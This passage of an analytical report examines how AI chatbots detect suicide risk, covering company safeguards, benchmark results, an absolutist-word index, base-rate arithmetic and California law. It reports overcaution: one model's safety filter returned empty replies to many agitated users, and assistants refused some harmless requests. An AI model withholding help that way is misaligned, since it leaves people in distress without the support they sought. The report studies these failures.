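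The most serious consequence of detection is that another person may be notified. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults nominate a friend or relative. If the automated system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour. The contact receives a brief notice, without any of the chat, only if the reviewers agree that the concern is serious. Human review lets the company set a lower threshold for the automated system than it could if every alert went straight to the contact.

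Anthropic uses training, written instructions that Claude receives before each conversation, and a separate classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations on Claude.ai. When the classifier flags a conversation, the site displays a banner with ways to reach a helpline or a trained person in the user's country. According to Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude*, the banner may also offer a digital safety plan, which a user fills in to prepare for times when they have suicidal thoughts.

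According to Anthropic's published protocol, Claude's classifier is meant to detect suicidal users, people who want advice on helping someone else, and fiction in which suicide or self-harm is a major theme. The banner therefore doesn't imply that the user is suicidal, and showing it to a novelist writing about suicide isn't a false alarm by the company's own standard. This approach avoids having to decide whether a despairing monologue belongs to the user or to a character, but it also shows helpline numbers to many people who don't need them.

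### What the published error rates measure

Neither company gives sensitivity or specificity in its accounts of these systems, and both figures are needed to judge a detector. OpenAI does note that catching a useful share of such rare conversations means accepting some false alarms. In an earlier post, *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that its classifier had sometimes underestimated how serious content was and said it was adjusting the thresholds.

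The companies instead publish how often the assistant replies well when a test presents it with a crisis. In OpenAI's automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, 91% of the updated GPT-5's replies met the company's standards, up from 77% for the August 2025 version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so the 9% failure rate does not apply to ordinary use. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which limits how precisely anyone can measure an improvement.

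OpenAI's figures from May 2026 are harder to interpret. Safe responses "improved by 50%" in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the signs were spread over several conversations. If these are relative increases, a 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, leaving 40% unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe.

Anthropic reports how often Claude models responded appropriately in tests, though it has since replaced those models. The table shows the rates for three of them when tested without the usual written instructions.

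| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Conversation over several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Real conversation that an older model had begun | 36% | 73% | 91% |

On these figures, handling a single alarming message is close to a solved problem. Longer conversations are harder, and the older model struggles most in the last row because it has to change course after a poor start. Later progress has been uneven. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* reports some regressions in responses to users who discuss suicide and self-harm, which the company largely addressed by updating the written instructions.

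Anthropic also found that Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of harmless requests on these subjects, or about one in 1,300. This figure doesn't measure the classifier's false alarms, because Claude can answer a question about suicide prevention in full while the classifier puts a banner above it.

### What independent tests found

Nix reported in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (TIME, 2026) that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer people to help. The date and findings match a study from the data company Scale AI. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages and set a weighted list of things a good reply should do in each conversation. Three language models judged whether each reply did them.

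The median model met 82.5% of the weighted criteria for recognising the crisis. The best met 93.3%, and the worst, Llama 4 Maverick, met 20.2%. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, its final reply missed at least one step the clinicians wanted for connecting the person with help.

Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these incomplete cases and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or an emergency service. The other 5.5% offered no route. If the sample is typical, models that recognised a crisis offered no route to human help about 2% of the time (0.353 × 0.055). More often, the advice was generic or incomplete, or the model gave it early in the conversation and left it out of its final reply.

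A better detector would not fix this. Rein and colleagues showed models a criterion they had failed, along with their own reply and another reply that met the criterion. The models could usually tell which reply met it, but in a blind choice they mostly chose to send their own. The failures seem to reflect a different standard for a good reply more than an inability to recognize the problem.

The recognition scores also need careful interpretation. Every conversation in the test involved someone in distress, so treating all users as suicidal would not lower a model's score. Of the seven qualities the clinicians judged, they agreed least on recognition, at 75.1%. They had no shared rule on whether a reply must name the person's distress or could show understanding in other ways, so a low score may mean that a model detected the danger but didn't mention it.

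One of the 25 models returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations, which Rein and colleagues attribute to a safety filter. This happened in 34.2% of conversations where the user was escalating but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. The filter was reacting to agitation rather than to suicide plans, and an absolutist index would risk the same mistake by missing people who write calmly.

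In other tests, too, obvious crises were no longer the main weakness. Transluce, a research organisation, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of leading models. It reported in August 2026 that newer models handled obvious crises much better than older ones. They still had trouble with creative writing and role-play, and some would help with a story even when its details suggested that it was about the user's own suicide. Apart from their helpline banners, the consumer apps were generally no safer than the same models used outside the apps.

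Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports similar results from Mpathic, a company that tested six models in 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the signs were subtle or built up slowly. *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (Petrova, 2025) describes a test of three chatbots that responded well to questions of very low or very high risk but inconsistently to those in between. If absolutist wording can improve detection, it would have to do so in these unclear cases.

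### How absolutist wording can enter unannounced

The first way absolutist language can influence a detector is through its training labels. Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*, trained a detector on about 232,000 Reddit posts. Half came from a forum for people with suicidal thoughts and were all labeled suicidal, while the other half came from a forum for teenagers and were labeled not suicidal. A network trained to separate two such forums will use any difference in wording that helps, such as a higher share of absolutist words, whether or not that difference shows that an individual is in danger.

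Text that a language model has written to order is a second route. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, wanted to test whether models recognise suicidal thoughts that a person only hints at. Real examples are scarce, so they had a model write 1,308 of them, a collection they call DeepSuiMind. The method had several steps:

1. Pick a pattern of thought, such as all-or-nothing thinking or an association between oneself and death.
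2. Replace any direct mention of death with something indirect, such as staring at a blank screen.
3. Add a realistic setback, such as a factory closure.
4. Have a language model write the text.
5. Keep it if two annotators both think it contains suicidal ideation.

All-or-nothing thinking is behind 11.7% of the texts, overgeneralisation behind 14.0% and "should" statements behind 12.0%. A model that has to write in these styles will probably use "always", "never" and "must". Anyone with the texts could check this by calculating their index. Li and colleagues cite Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone among the evidence that hidden thoughts of suicide show up in language, but that study counted words in posts on openly suicidal forums and did not measure hidden thoughts.

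The result is circular. Each text's label reflects one model's and two annotators' idea of suicidal writing, even though some of the situations came from real Reddit posts, so a second model can score well by reproducing the same stereotype. If a developer trained an assistant on such texts or rewarded it for flagging them, the assistant could learn to treat "I always ruin everything" as a warning sign without anybody deciding that it should. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions using DeepSuiMind, but developers could easily produce similar texts themselves.

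DistressBench shows how easily one line in a prompt can become a standard. Rein and colleagues had a language model draft the criteria for most conversations from a fixed list of seven qualities, including safety disclaimers. As a result, every conversation has a criterion about disclaimers, and the median model meets only 8.3% of them. The researchers note that this reflects how they built the test and is not a clinical finding. Clinicians rewrote 88.5% of the drafted criteria, but the criteria still covered the same seven qualities.

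A detector's instructions are a third route. Song and colleagues publish the prompts they gave to language models, and the one for a "balanced" expert includes sample messages with the correct labels. Four of the five suicidal samples contain a word from the 19-word list, as in "completely alone" and "everything feels meaningless", but only one of the nine non-suicidal samples does ("everyone feels this way sometimes"). The prompt never mentions absolutist words, and the researchers probably did not notice the pattern, but a language model can copy patterns in its examples as well as follow its instructions.

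Another of their prompts tells the model to label any ambiguous text as suicidal, which makes the wording almost irrelevant. Its warning signs include offering to help others, asking about the meaning of life and being nervous about asking someone out. The table shows how different instructions changed the same model's results. The figures for other Reddit posts are calculated from the published scores.

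| Detector | Suicidal Reddit posts flagged | Other Reddit posts flagged | DeepSuiMind texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, told to flag anything ambiguous | Over 99.9% | 82% | 99% |
| GPT-5, told to be conservative | 90% | 15% | 56% |
| GPT-5, told to be balanced | 85% | 14% | 52% |
| BERT, a small model trained on these forums | 97% | 2% | 88% |
| A program that always answers "suicidal" | 100% | 100% | 100% |

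With the most sensitive instructions, GPT-5 flagged about four in five of the teenagers' posts. The same instructions look excellent on DeepSuiMind because that collection has no non-suicidal texts, so false alarms are impossible. The last row would score highest there. Song and colleagues proposed the sensitive prompt as one of several votes in a full system, and a developer who copied only the prompt would lose the protection of the other votes.

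### Rewriting messages to see whether the words matter

A developer can test whether a detector reacts to absolutist words by changing only those words in a message. The cook in the opening example wrote "I always burn everything. The rice is completely ruined and the whole flat smells." A version without the absolutist words is "I keep burning my food. The rice is ruined and the flat smells." For the user who had found a home for the dog, the developer can add an absolutist word, changing "I feel calm now" to "I feel completely calm now". A detector meant to identify danger should give the same result for both versions of each message.

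Changing a message's wording without changing its meaning is hard. "Nothing helps" and "Little helps" are different claims, and a crisis counsellor would be right to react differently to them. A developer can instead remove words that only add force, such as "completely" in "completely ruined", to test whether a detector reacts to forceful language in general. Replacing a listed word with an unlisted one, so that "Everyone has left me" becomes "Nobody has stayed with me", tests whether the detector depends on particular words. People who don't know the purpose of the test should then rate each pair of messages, and the developer should drop any pair that differs in meaning or urgency.

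The test also needs a control, because a language model may change its answer after any rewording. A second set of rewrites should change words unrelated to totality, such as "flat" to "apartment".

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 pairs. In 60 of them the detector flags only the absolutist version, and in 20 it flags only the plain one. The net effect is (60 − 20) / 1,000, or 4 percentage points. McNemar's test, which suits paired decisions like these, uses only the pairs where the answer changed:

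χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

Here *b* is 60 and *c* is 20, so the result is 1,600 / 80 = 20, far above the usual significance threshold of 3.84. If the neutral rewrites gave 22 and 18, the result would be 0.4, and the developer could conclude that absolutist words in particular were changing the detector's output.

Researchers should report the effect separately for messages from people at risk and for harmless messages. If the flagging rate rises by four points, the extra flags might be welcome among people at risk, but they would all be false alarms among people asking about burnt rice.

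### Adding the index to a model that already has the text

Even if a detector ignores absolutist words, it might do better by using them. To find out, a researcher can fit two models to the same people. One uses only the detector's score, and the other adds the absolutist index:

log odds of being at risk = *a* + *b* × detector's score + *c* × absolutist index

The researcher then compares the two AUCs on people left out of the fitting. The labels have to come from something other than the messages, such as a clinical interview. If annotators labelled the messages, the test would show only whether the index helps predict their opinions.

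The likely gain depends on how well each measure works and how much they overlap. If both follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups, the combined effect size *D* is given by:

*D*² = (*d*₁² + *d*₂² − 2*r* *d*₁*d*₂) / (1 − *r*²)

where *d*₁ is the detector's effect size, *d*₂ is the index's, and *r* is the correlation between the two within each group. Take an imaginary detector with an AUC of 0.85, which means a *d*₁ of about 1.47. In ChatGPT histories, Sehgal and colleagues found an effect of only 0.22 for absolutist words, and that was for depression. If the index had the same effect here and did not overlap with the detector at all, it would raise the AUC from 0.850 to 0.853. With a correlation of just 0.15, the gain would vanish.

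The forum posts showed a larger effect, 0.87 between individual members of suicidal ideation and control forums. With that effect, the AUC would rise to 0.886 if the index and the detector did not overlap, or to 0.861 if their correlation were 0.3. Some overlap is almost certain, because the detector has already processed every word that the index counts. The index can help only where the detector has given those words the wrong weight, or where the index covers months of messages that the detector never received.

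Song and colleagues come nearest to this second test, although they did not use an absolutist index. They had a language model extract other features from each post, including its level of distress, any plan, any farewell and whether the language was exaggerated, then combined models based on these features with BERT. This raised F1, a score that balances precision and recall, from 97.19% to 97.39% on the Reddit posts that were difficult for BERT. On DeepSuiMind, F1 rose by five points, but flagging everything would have raised it slightly more. If directly assessing plans and farewells adds only 0.2 points, counting "always" and "never" seems unlikely to add much.

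In the forum study, controlling for just a few other categories of words removed most of the difference in absolutist word use. A modern language model can use far more information than those categories provide.

### What the law asks of detection

The California Legislature's *CA SB243* bars an operator from letting a "companion chatbot" engage with users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website. The California State Assembly lists the protocol requirement as existing law in its analyses of later bills.

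The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service when they express suicidal thoughts. Operators therefore need some way to detect when this happens, but they do not have to infer danger from a user's writing style.

SB 243 also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation, but doesn't list the methods that qualify. The forum study appeared in a scientific journal, but it would give a company a poor basis for claiming that an absolutist index measures anyone's suicidal thoughts. Its data separate suicidal from depressed people only a little better than chance.

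Anthropic's protocol does not name SB 243, but it has a section headed "Evidence-based Methods". The section refers to in-house expertise, outside partners, established frameworks and good industry practice. It cites no study and gives no error rate, so a reader cannot tell how well the detection works or which signs it relies on.

From 1 July 2027, California will also require operators to file a yearly report with the state's Office of Suicide Prevention that includes the number of times they referred users to a crisis service. That number will combine correct referrals with false alarms and leave out the people the system missed. If an operator lowered its threshold for referral, it would report more referrals, but the public would not know whether it had found more people in danger.

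The law's scope is also disputed. An industry group, the California Broadband & Video Association, has told the California State Assembly that it defines companion chatbots too broadly. A stricter bill, AB 1064, would have kept companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm away from minors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to the Assembly, but promised a new bill that would build on SB 243 to protect young people.

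## How many users a threshold would flag and miss

The number of referrals an operator reports to California will depend on both how many of its users are in danger and how good its detector is. When few users are in danger, false alarms can far outnumber correct flags. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

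### How common crisis conversations are

The best public estimates come from OpenAI's October 2025 post. In a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users had conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". About 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. An estimated 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which partly overlaps with the other estimates.

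OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports a total of 1.2 billion weekly users. If the 0.15% rate still holds, 1.8 million of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week.

The 0.15% figure could be too high or too low. If OpenAI's measurement wrongly counted one user in 2,000, a third of the 0.15% would be mistakes. It also leaves out people who are planning suicide but don't mention it. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially, but its May 2026 update describes such cases only as uncommon and gives no new percentage.

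### One threshold from start to finish

Suppose an assistant flags every user whose absolutist index is above 1.80%, the average on the suicidal ideation forums. Suppose also that users at risk, meaning OpenAI's 0.15%, write like members of those forums (standard deviation 1.04), and that everyone else writes like the control members (average 0.97%, standard deviation 0.85). These averages and standard deviations are the person-level figures that Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone published.

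If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a threshold set at the at-risk group's average of 1.80 flags half of that group, so the sensitivity is 50%. For everyone else, the threshold is (1.80 − 0.97) / 0.85 = 0.98 standard deviations above average. About 84% of them score below it, so the specificity is about 84%.

The positive predictive value combines these figures with the base rate:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

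Only 0.45% of flags, or about one in 220, would be correct. Each week, the gate would flag 0.9 million people at risk, miss another 0.9 million and raise about 197 million false alarms. The index does contain some information, since flagging the same number of users at random would find only 0.3 million of the people at risk. But it is too weak to flag users accurately when there are 666 users not at risk for every one who is.

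Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags a week | Misses a week | False alarms a week | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 78% | 51% | 1.4 million | 0.4 million | 582 million | 0.24% (1 in 420) |
| 1.80% | 50% | 84% | 0.9 million | 0.9 million | 197 million | 0.45% (1 in 220) |
| 2.7% | 19% | 98% | 0.3 million | 1.5 million | 25 million | 1.4% (1 in 73) |

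The lowest threshold would flag nearly half of all users. The highest would miss four in five people at risk, and 72 of every 73 flags would be wrong.

The threshold would be even less useful for identifying users with signs of psychosis. At 1.80%, it would flag about 22% of people who write like members of the schizophrenia forums, compared with 16% of people who write like the controls.

### What a usable gate would need

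Suppose a developer wanted to find 80% of the people at risk and wanted one in ten flags to be correct. At a base rate of 0.15%, that requires a specificity of about 98.9%. With the absolutist index, a threshold low enough to find 80% would have a specificity of only 48%.

If the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, meeting the developer's target requires an effect size of about 3.1 and an AUC of 0.99. The effect size for individual forum members was 0.87. The forum-level effect for depression also happens to be 3.1, so a reader who mistook it for a person-level effect might conclude that the index was good enough. At OpenAI's scale, even a gate that met the target would raise 13 million false alarms a week.

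### Which way the assumptions err

The bell-curve assumption implies that about 13% of control group members have an index below zero, which is impossible. The real scores are skewed by a long tail of high values, so Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone transformed them to reduce the skew before running their tests. A gamma distribution is also skewed, stops at zero, and can match the averages and standard deviations of the forum data. Replacing the bell curves with gamma curves hardly changes the results at a threshold of 1.80%, but at 2.7% it raises the number of false alarms from 25 million to 56 million and lowers the positive predictive value from 1.4% to 0.55%.

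The apparent benefit of a strict threshold comes mostly from the shape of the curve. A threshold of 3.9% would have a positive predictive value of 10% on the bell curves, where it would find 2% of the people at risk, but only 0.6% on the gamma curves.

Forum members also don't represent an assistant's users well. ChatGPT users write far fewer absolutist words, so a threshold of 1.80% would flag fewer people with long histories than the table suggests and miss more of those at risk. A developer could lower the threshold for ChatGPT, but that would not make people at risk differ from other users as much as they do on the forums. If the effect size for suicide risk were only 0.22, as Sehgal and colleagues found for depression, a threshold that flagged 16% of other users would flag 22% of people at risk, and about one flag in 490 would be correct.

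Counting noise biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Without it, the forum effect might be about 1.3, and a threshold with 84% specificity would flag 61% of the people at risk, but only about one flag in 180 would be correct.

Those figures apply to a gate that scores each person once a week on a few hundred words or more. A gate that scored every message separately would do much worse, because a single listed word puts any 20-word message above 1.80%. At OpenAI's base rate of 0.05% of messages, about one flagged message in 1,200 would come from a relevant conversation. An ordinary user who sent ten 20-word messages in a week would have an 86% chance of being flagged at least once.

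OpenAI's base rate of 0.15% counts people whose conversations contain explicit signs, and an assistant can recognise many of them without the index. Nobody knows how many others conceal their intentions, or whether those people use more absolutist words. If including them raised the base rate to 1%, and they wrote like members of the suicidal ideation forums, the positive predictive value would be about 3%.

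### A therapy app or crisis line

In some services, a far larger share of users is at risk, which makes the positive predictive value much higher. *Machine learning strategies for predicting pediatric suicidal behaviors* describes a model for young patients in a Brazilian emergency setting that detected suicidal ideation with a sensitivity and specificity of 78% each. Its positive predictive value was 36%, which implies that roughly one patient in seven had suicidal thoughts. If a model with the same sensitivity and specificity screened ChatGPT's users, its positive predictive value would be about 0.5%.

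If 10% of a therapy app's users are at risk, the positive predictive value in the earlier calculation rises to 25%. But that calculation assumes that users who aren't at risk write like members of asthma or parenting forums. Many therapy app users are depressed, so members of the depression forums are a fairer comparison. Absolutist words made up an average of 1.45% of their writing, with a standard deviation of 1.00, so a threshold of 1.80% would flag 36% of them.

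| Base rate | Positive predictive value if other users resemble control members | Positive predictive value if other users resemble depression forum members |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 0.45% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 3% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 25% | 13% |
| 30% | 57% | 37% |

Among 1,000 therapy app users, 100 of them at risk, the gate would flag 377, 50 of them correctly. With about one correct flag in eight, asking everyone flagged a follow-up question might be reasonable. But the gate would miss the other 50 at-risk users, who make up 8% of the 623 it did not flag. It would therefore change a user's estimated chance of being at risk from 10% to either 13% or 8%. Few if any actions seem right at 13% and wrong at 8%, so a service in this position would do better to ask all 1,000 users the follow-up question.

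On a suicide helpline, most callers may have suicidal thoughts, so a threshold that flags such thoughts would have a high positive predictive value but wouldn't help staff, who need to know which callers are in the most immediate danger. The forum figures don't measure that.

### How clinical prediction models compare

Researchers have long tried to predict suicide from much richer information than word counts. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019) reviewed 64 models from studies with more than 14 million participants. Most models classified at least 80% of people correctly overall, but most had a positive predictive value of 1% or less for deaths by suicide. The review concluded that the models were not ready for clinical use.

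Overall accuracy says little when the outcome is rare. A program that never flagged anybody would be right about 99.85% of ChatGPT's users.

Individual studies give a better idea of what a good model can do. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* and *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* describe models that use health records to predict suicide attempts in the 90 days after a visit, with AUCs of about 0.85 and 0.86. *Prediction of suicide attempts* covers emergency department patients at unusually high risk, about 12% of whom made an attempt within a month. The base rates in the table, except for OpenAI's, are calculated from the other published figures.

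| Model | Base rate | Share flagged | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolutist index above 1.80%, ChatGPT users | 0.15% | 16% | 50% | 0.45% |
| Health records, mental health visits (*Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*) | 0.6% | 5% | 43% | 5.4% |
| Health records, mental health visits (*Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*) | 0.6% | 1% | 18% | 11% |
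| Best one-month model, emergency patients (*Prediction of suicide attempts*) | 12% | 25% | 65% | 31% |

The clinical models predict attempts, whereas the first row concerns people who have already expressed planning or intent. Even so, at the threshold where one flag in nine was correct, a model that used people's medical histories missed 82% of attempts. A simpler version with less detail about the timing of past events did almost as well, with a positive predictive value of 10%. Better questions may help more than more elaborate models, since the emergency patients' own answers predicted attempts in the next month better than their records did, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.71.

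Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) argue in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* that a model can be useful despite a low positive predictive value, and that critics have relied too much on this measure. (Fazel helped to develop one of the models they defend.) How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens to the people flagged, and a cheap, harmless response can be worthwhile even if few of them are in danger. Seyedsalehi and Fazel cite an economic study of American primary care, which found that safety planning with follow-up phone calls would be cost-effective if at least 0.8% of the patients flagged attempted suicide, provided that specificity was 95%. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the minimum was 1.7%.

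This is a serious argument for the absolutist index, but nearly everyone flagged would be a false positive. On the bell curves, a threshold of about 2.4% has a specificity of 95%, and 0.9% of the people it flags express planning or intent. On the gamma curves, that share falls to 0.55%. Many of the people correctly flagged will not make an attempt, and OpenAI would have to phone about 60 million people a week.

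Seyedsalehi and Fazel also prefer that a model give each person a probability rather than sort people into high and low risk. A threshold of 1.80% treats an index of 1.79% and one of 1.81% differently, though they indicate almost the same risk. For the absolutist index, the probabilities are low. On the bell curves, a ChatGPT user with an index of exactly 1.80% has about a 0.2% chance of being at risk, compared with 0.15% for users in general. At an index of 2.7%, the chance is about 0.7%.

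*Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) describes the role of clinical models in assessing risk as still debated. Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no study that had tested whether using a suicide prediction model improves patient outcomes.

### Using the index to order a queue

An assistant could use the index to decide who gets attention first instead of who gets it at all. If staff eventually reach everyone, ranking errors make some users wait longer but don't produce false alarms or misses in the usual sense. Ranking also needs no threshold, so how the scores are distributed matters less.

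Suppose 1,000 users of a therapy app are waiting for a person to read their messages, and 100 of them are at risk. If the messages are read in random order, a user at risk waits behind about 500 others on average. If those at risk write like members of the suicidal ideation forums and the rest write like members of the depression forums, sorting by the index reduces that to about 410. A detector with an AUC of 0.85 would reduce it to about 185.

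The difference matters most when staff can read only some of the messages. The first 200 people would include 20 of those at risk if the order were random, about 30 if the index ranked them, and about 66 if the better detector did. Finding ten more people is a real gain over random order, but it doesn't justify using the index if the service has a better detector or could ask everyone one question about suicide before they join the queue.

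Short messages would reduce the gain further, because most of the queue would be tied at zero. Sorting could also make some people, such as the user who wrote calmly about finding a home for the dog, wait longer than they would have in order of arrival.

A queue that is too long to finish also acts as a gate, because the score of the last person reviewers reach becomes the threshold and everyone below it goes unread. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it had to work through. If reviewers could read 100,000 users' conversations a week, they would reach fewer than one in 10,000 of OpenAI's users.

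## What false alarms and misses cost

The number of false alarms worth accepting depends on what the assistant does when it flags someone. A false alarm that sends a conversation to a reviewer wastes a few minutes of the reviewer's time, while one that sends a police officer to someone's door may do lasting harm.

### A rule for when to act

Suppose a user has a probability *p* of being at risk. Let *M* be the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Leaving the user alone has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Acting is the better choice when the first is larger, which rearranges to:

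act when *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Only the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm matters. *M*, the harm that the action would have prevented, is easy to overstate. If the action rarely helps, *M* is much smaller than the harm of a death.

The table applies the rule to ChatGPT users and the 1.80% threshold from the last section. About 0.45% of the users the threshold flags are at risk, compared with about 0.09% of those it doesn't flag. The cost ratios are invented.

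| Action | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Act above | Flagged user (0.45%) | Unflagged user (0.09%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a second automated check | 5,000 | 0.02% | Act | Act |
| Showing a helpline number | 500 | 0.2% | Act | Don't act |
| Calling emergency services | 20 | 4.8% | Don't act | Don't act |

The gate changes the decision only in the middle row. In general, it matters only if a miss is between about 220 and 1,100 times as bad as a false alarm. Outside that range the assistant doesn't need the index, because it should act for no one below the range and for everyone above it.

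The ratio also has to suit the definition of risk. On the therapy app in the last section, 13% of flagged users and 8% of the others were at risk, defined as having suicidal thoughts. Both figures are above 4.8%, so at a ratio of 20 the app would send an ambulance to every user. That is absurd, because most people with suicidal thoughts are in no immediate danger and an ambulance would do little for them. Under this definition, a miss would have to count for far less.

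### Reading again and asking

The mildest response to a flag is to have a slower, more capable model check the whole conversation. The user notices nothing, and a false alarm wastes only computing time. If a person reads the conversation instead, a false alarm also takes away some of the user's privacy.

The greater danger is that an assistant might pay less attention to users with a low score. *Effective communication in eliciting and responding to suicidal thoughts* (McCabe, Garside and colleagues, 2016) cites a British inquiry into suicides among people who had been in contact with mental health services, which found that staff had classified most of them as low risk at their final contact. This may be partly because most patients are rated low risk, but a low rating was little reassurance even from a professional who had met the person.

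A direct question about suicide is the next step up. Researchers have repeatedly found no sign that asking plants the idea, as many people fear. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) pooled research from 13 articles and found no significant harm. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues pooled eight studies that compared people who were asked about suicide or self-harm with people who were not. Asking had no significant effect on suicidal thoughts or behaviour, self-harm or distress, though the researchers wanted more high-quality trials before drawing a firm conclusion.

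Repeated questions seem safe for most people too. National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* describes a study of 192 children, with an average age of 10, who answered questions about suicide every week or month for a year. Those who had answered more often were not significantly more likely to report suicidal thoughts. (Every child answered the questions, so there was no unscreened group for comparison.)

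However, the averages hide some people's bad reactions. In *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues (2023) studied 82 people with current suicidal thoughts, asking them about those thoughts four times a day for three weeks. Average mood ratings did not worsen, but 22% of participants said afterwards that the questions had lowered their mood, and 18% said the questions had affected their suicidal thoughts. People with more severe symptoms were more likely to report these effects.

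All these people had agreed to answer questions about their mental health. Someone asking how to rescue burnt rice hasn't, and might find a sudden question about suicide baffling or insulting. That is unpleasant but not dangerous, so the evidence supports a fairly low threshold for asking.

A question can also provide information that the user's ordinary wording does not. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* reports that a program judging people's need for help from their written answers seemed to miss suicidal thoughts especially. Adding an explicit question about suicide significantly improved its results. Part of the gain came from the test's design, because the therapists whose judgments it was scored against had just assessed each person for suicidality.

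The phrasing of questions about self-harm matters a great deal. *Asking about self-harm during risk assessment in psychosocial assessments* analysed what staff said to patients in an emergency department. More than half of their questions were leading and invited the answer "no", like "You're not thinking of hurting yourself, are you?" Patients disclosed self-harm in 8% of replies to such questions, compared with 65% when the question invited a "yes". Staff may have phrased questions to fit what they already suspected, which would exaggerate the difference. Even so, a developer can easily avoid questions that invite a "no".

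### Showing a helpline number

Showing a helpline number takes little effort, but many people ignore it. About 3,800 people a month complete a self-test for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch helpline's website. Around 70% of them have severe suicidal thoughts, yet fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline, according to Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*.

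The researchers ran a randomised trial with 1,222 people who had severe suicidal thoughts and little inclination to contact the helpline. Each person chose a reason for holding back, most often that their problems were not serious enough. Half then saw a message that addressed their reason and quoted a help-seeker and counsellors, and the rest saw the usual general advice.

Everyone who reached the end could choose between a button that led to the helpline and one that closed the page. Of the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those who saw the tailored message chose the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the others. The tailored message therefore had no immediate benefit, although people who saw it rated themselves slightly more likely to get in touch later.

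A direct button looks promising, since about a third of a reluctant group used it. But both groups in the trial had the button, so we can't tell how much difference it made. The participants had also visited a suicide helpline's website and taken a test, unlike most AI assistant users flagged for their wording. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, a smartphone tool promoted crisis services. People rated the tool as easy to use, but few used the services.

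People who turn to AI in a crisis may be especially reluctant to contact a helpline. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to AI in a crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had kept recommending one. One person grew frustrated with the repeated advice and went to sleep.

The chatbots may still have helped, because 60% of respondents went on to do something constructive, such as using a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, seeking professional care or talking to someone they knew. The survey had no comparison group, and only four people described active suicidal thoughts, so it offers little evidence about the most urgent cases.

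For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed six users and ten mental health professionals about chatbots declining to discuss something or referring the user elsewhere. One user avoided 988, the American crisis line, partly because calling it could bring the police. Another felt "infantilized" when a chatbot told them to see a doctor. One professional thought that giving users only a phone number could feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them". The professionals still mostly favoured referral, because they considered crisis support from a chatbot riskier.

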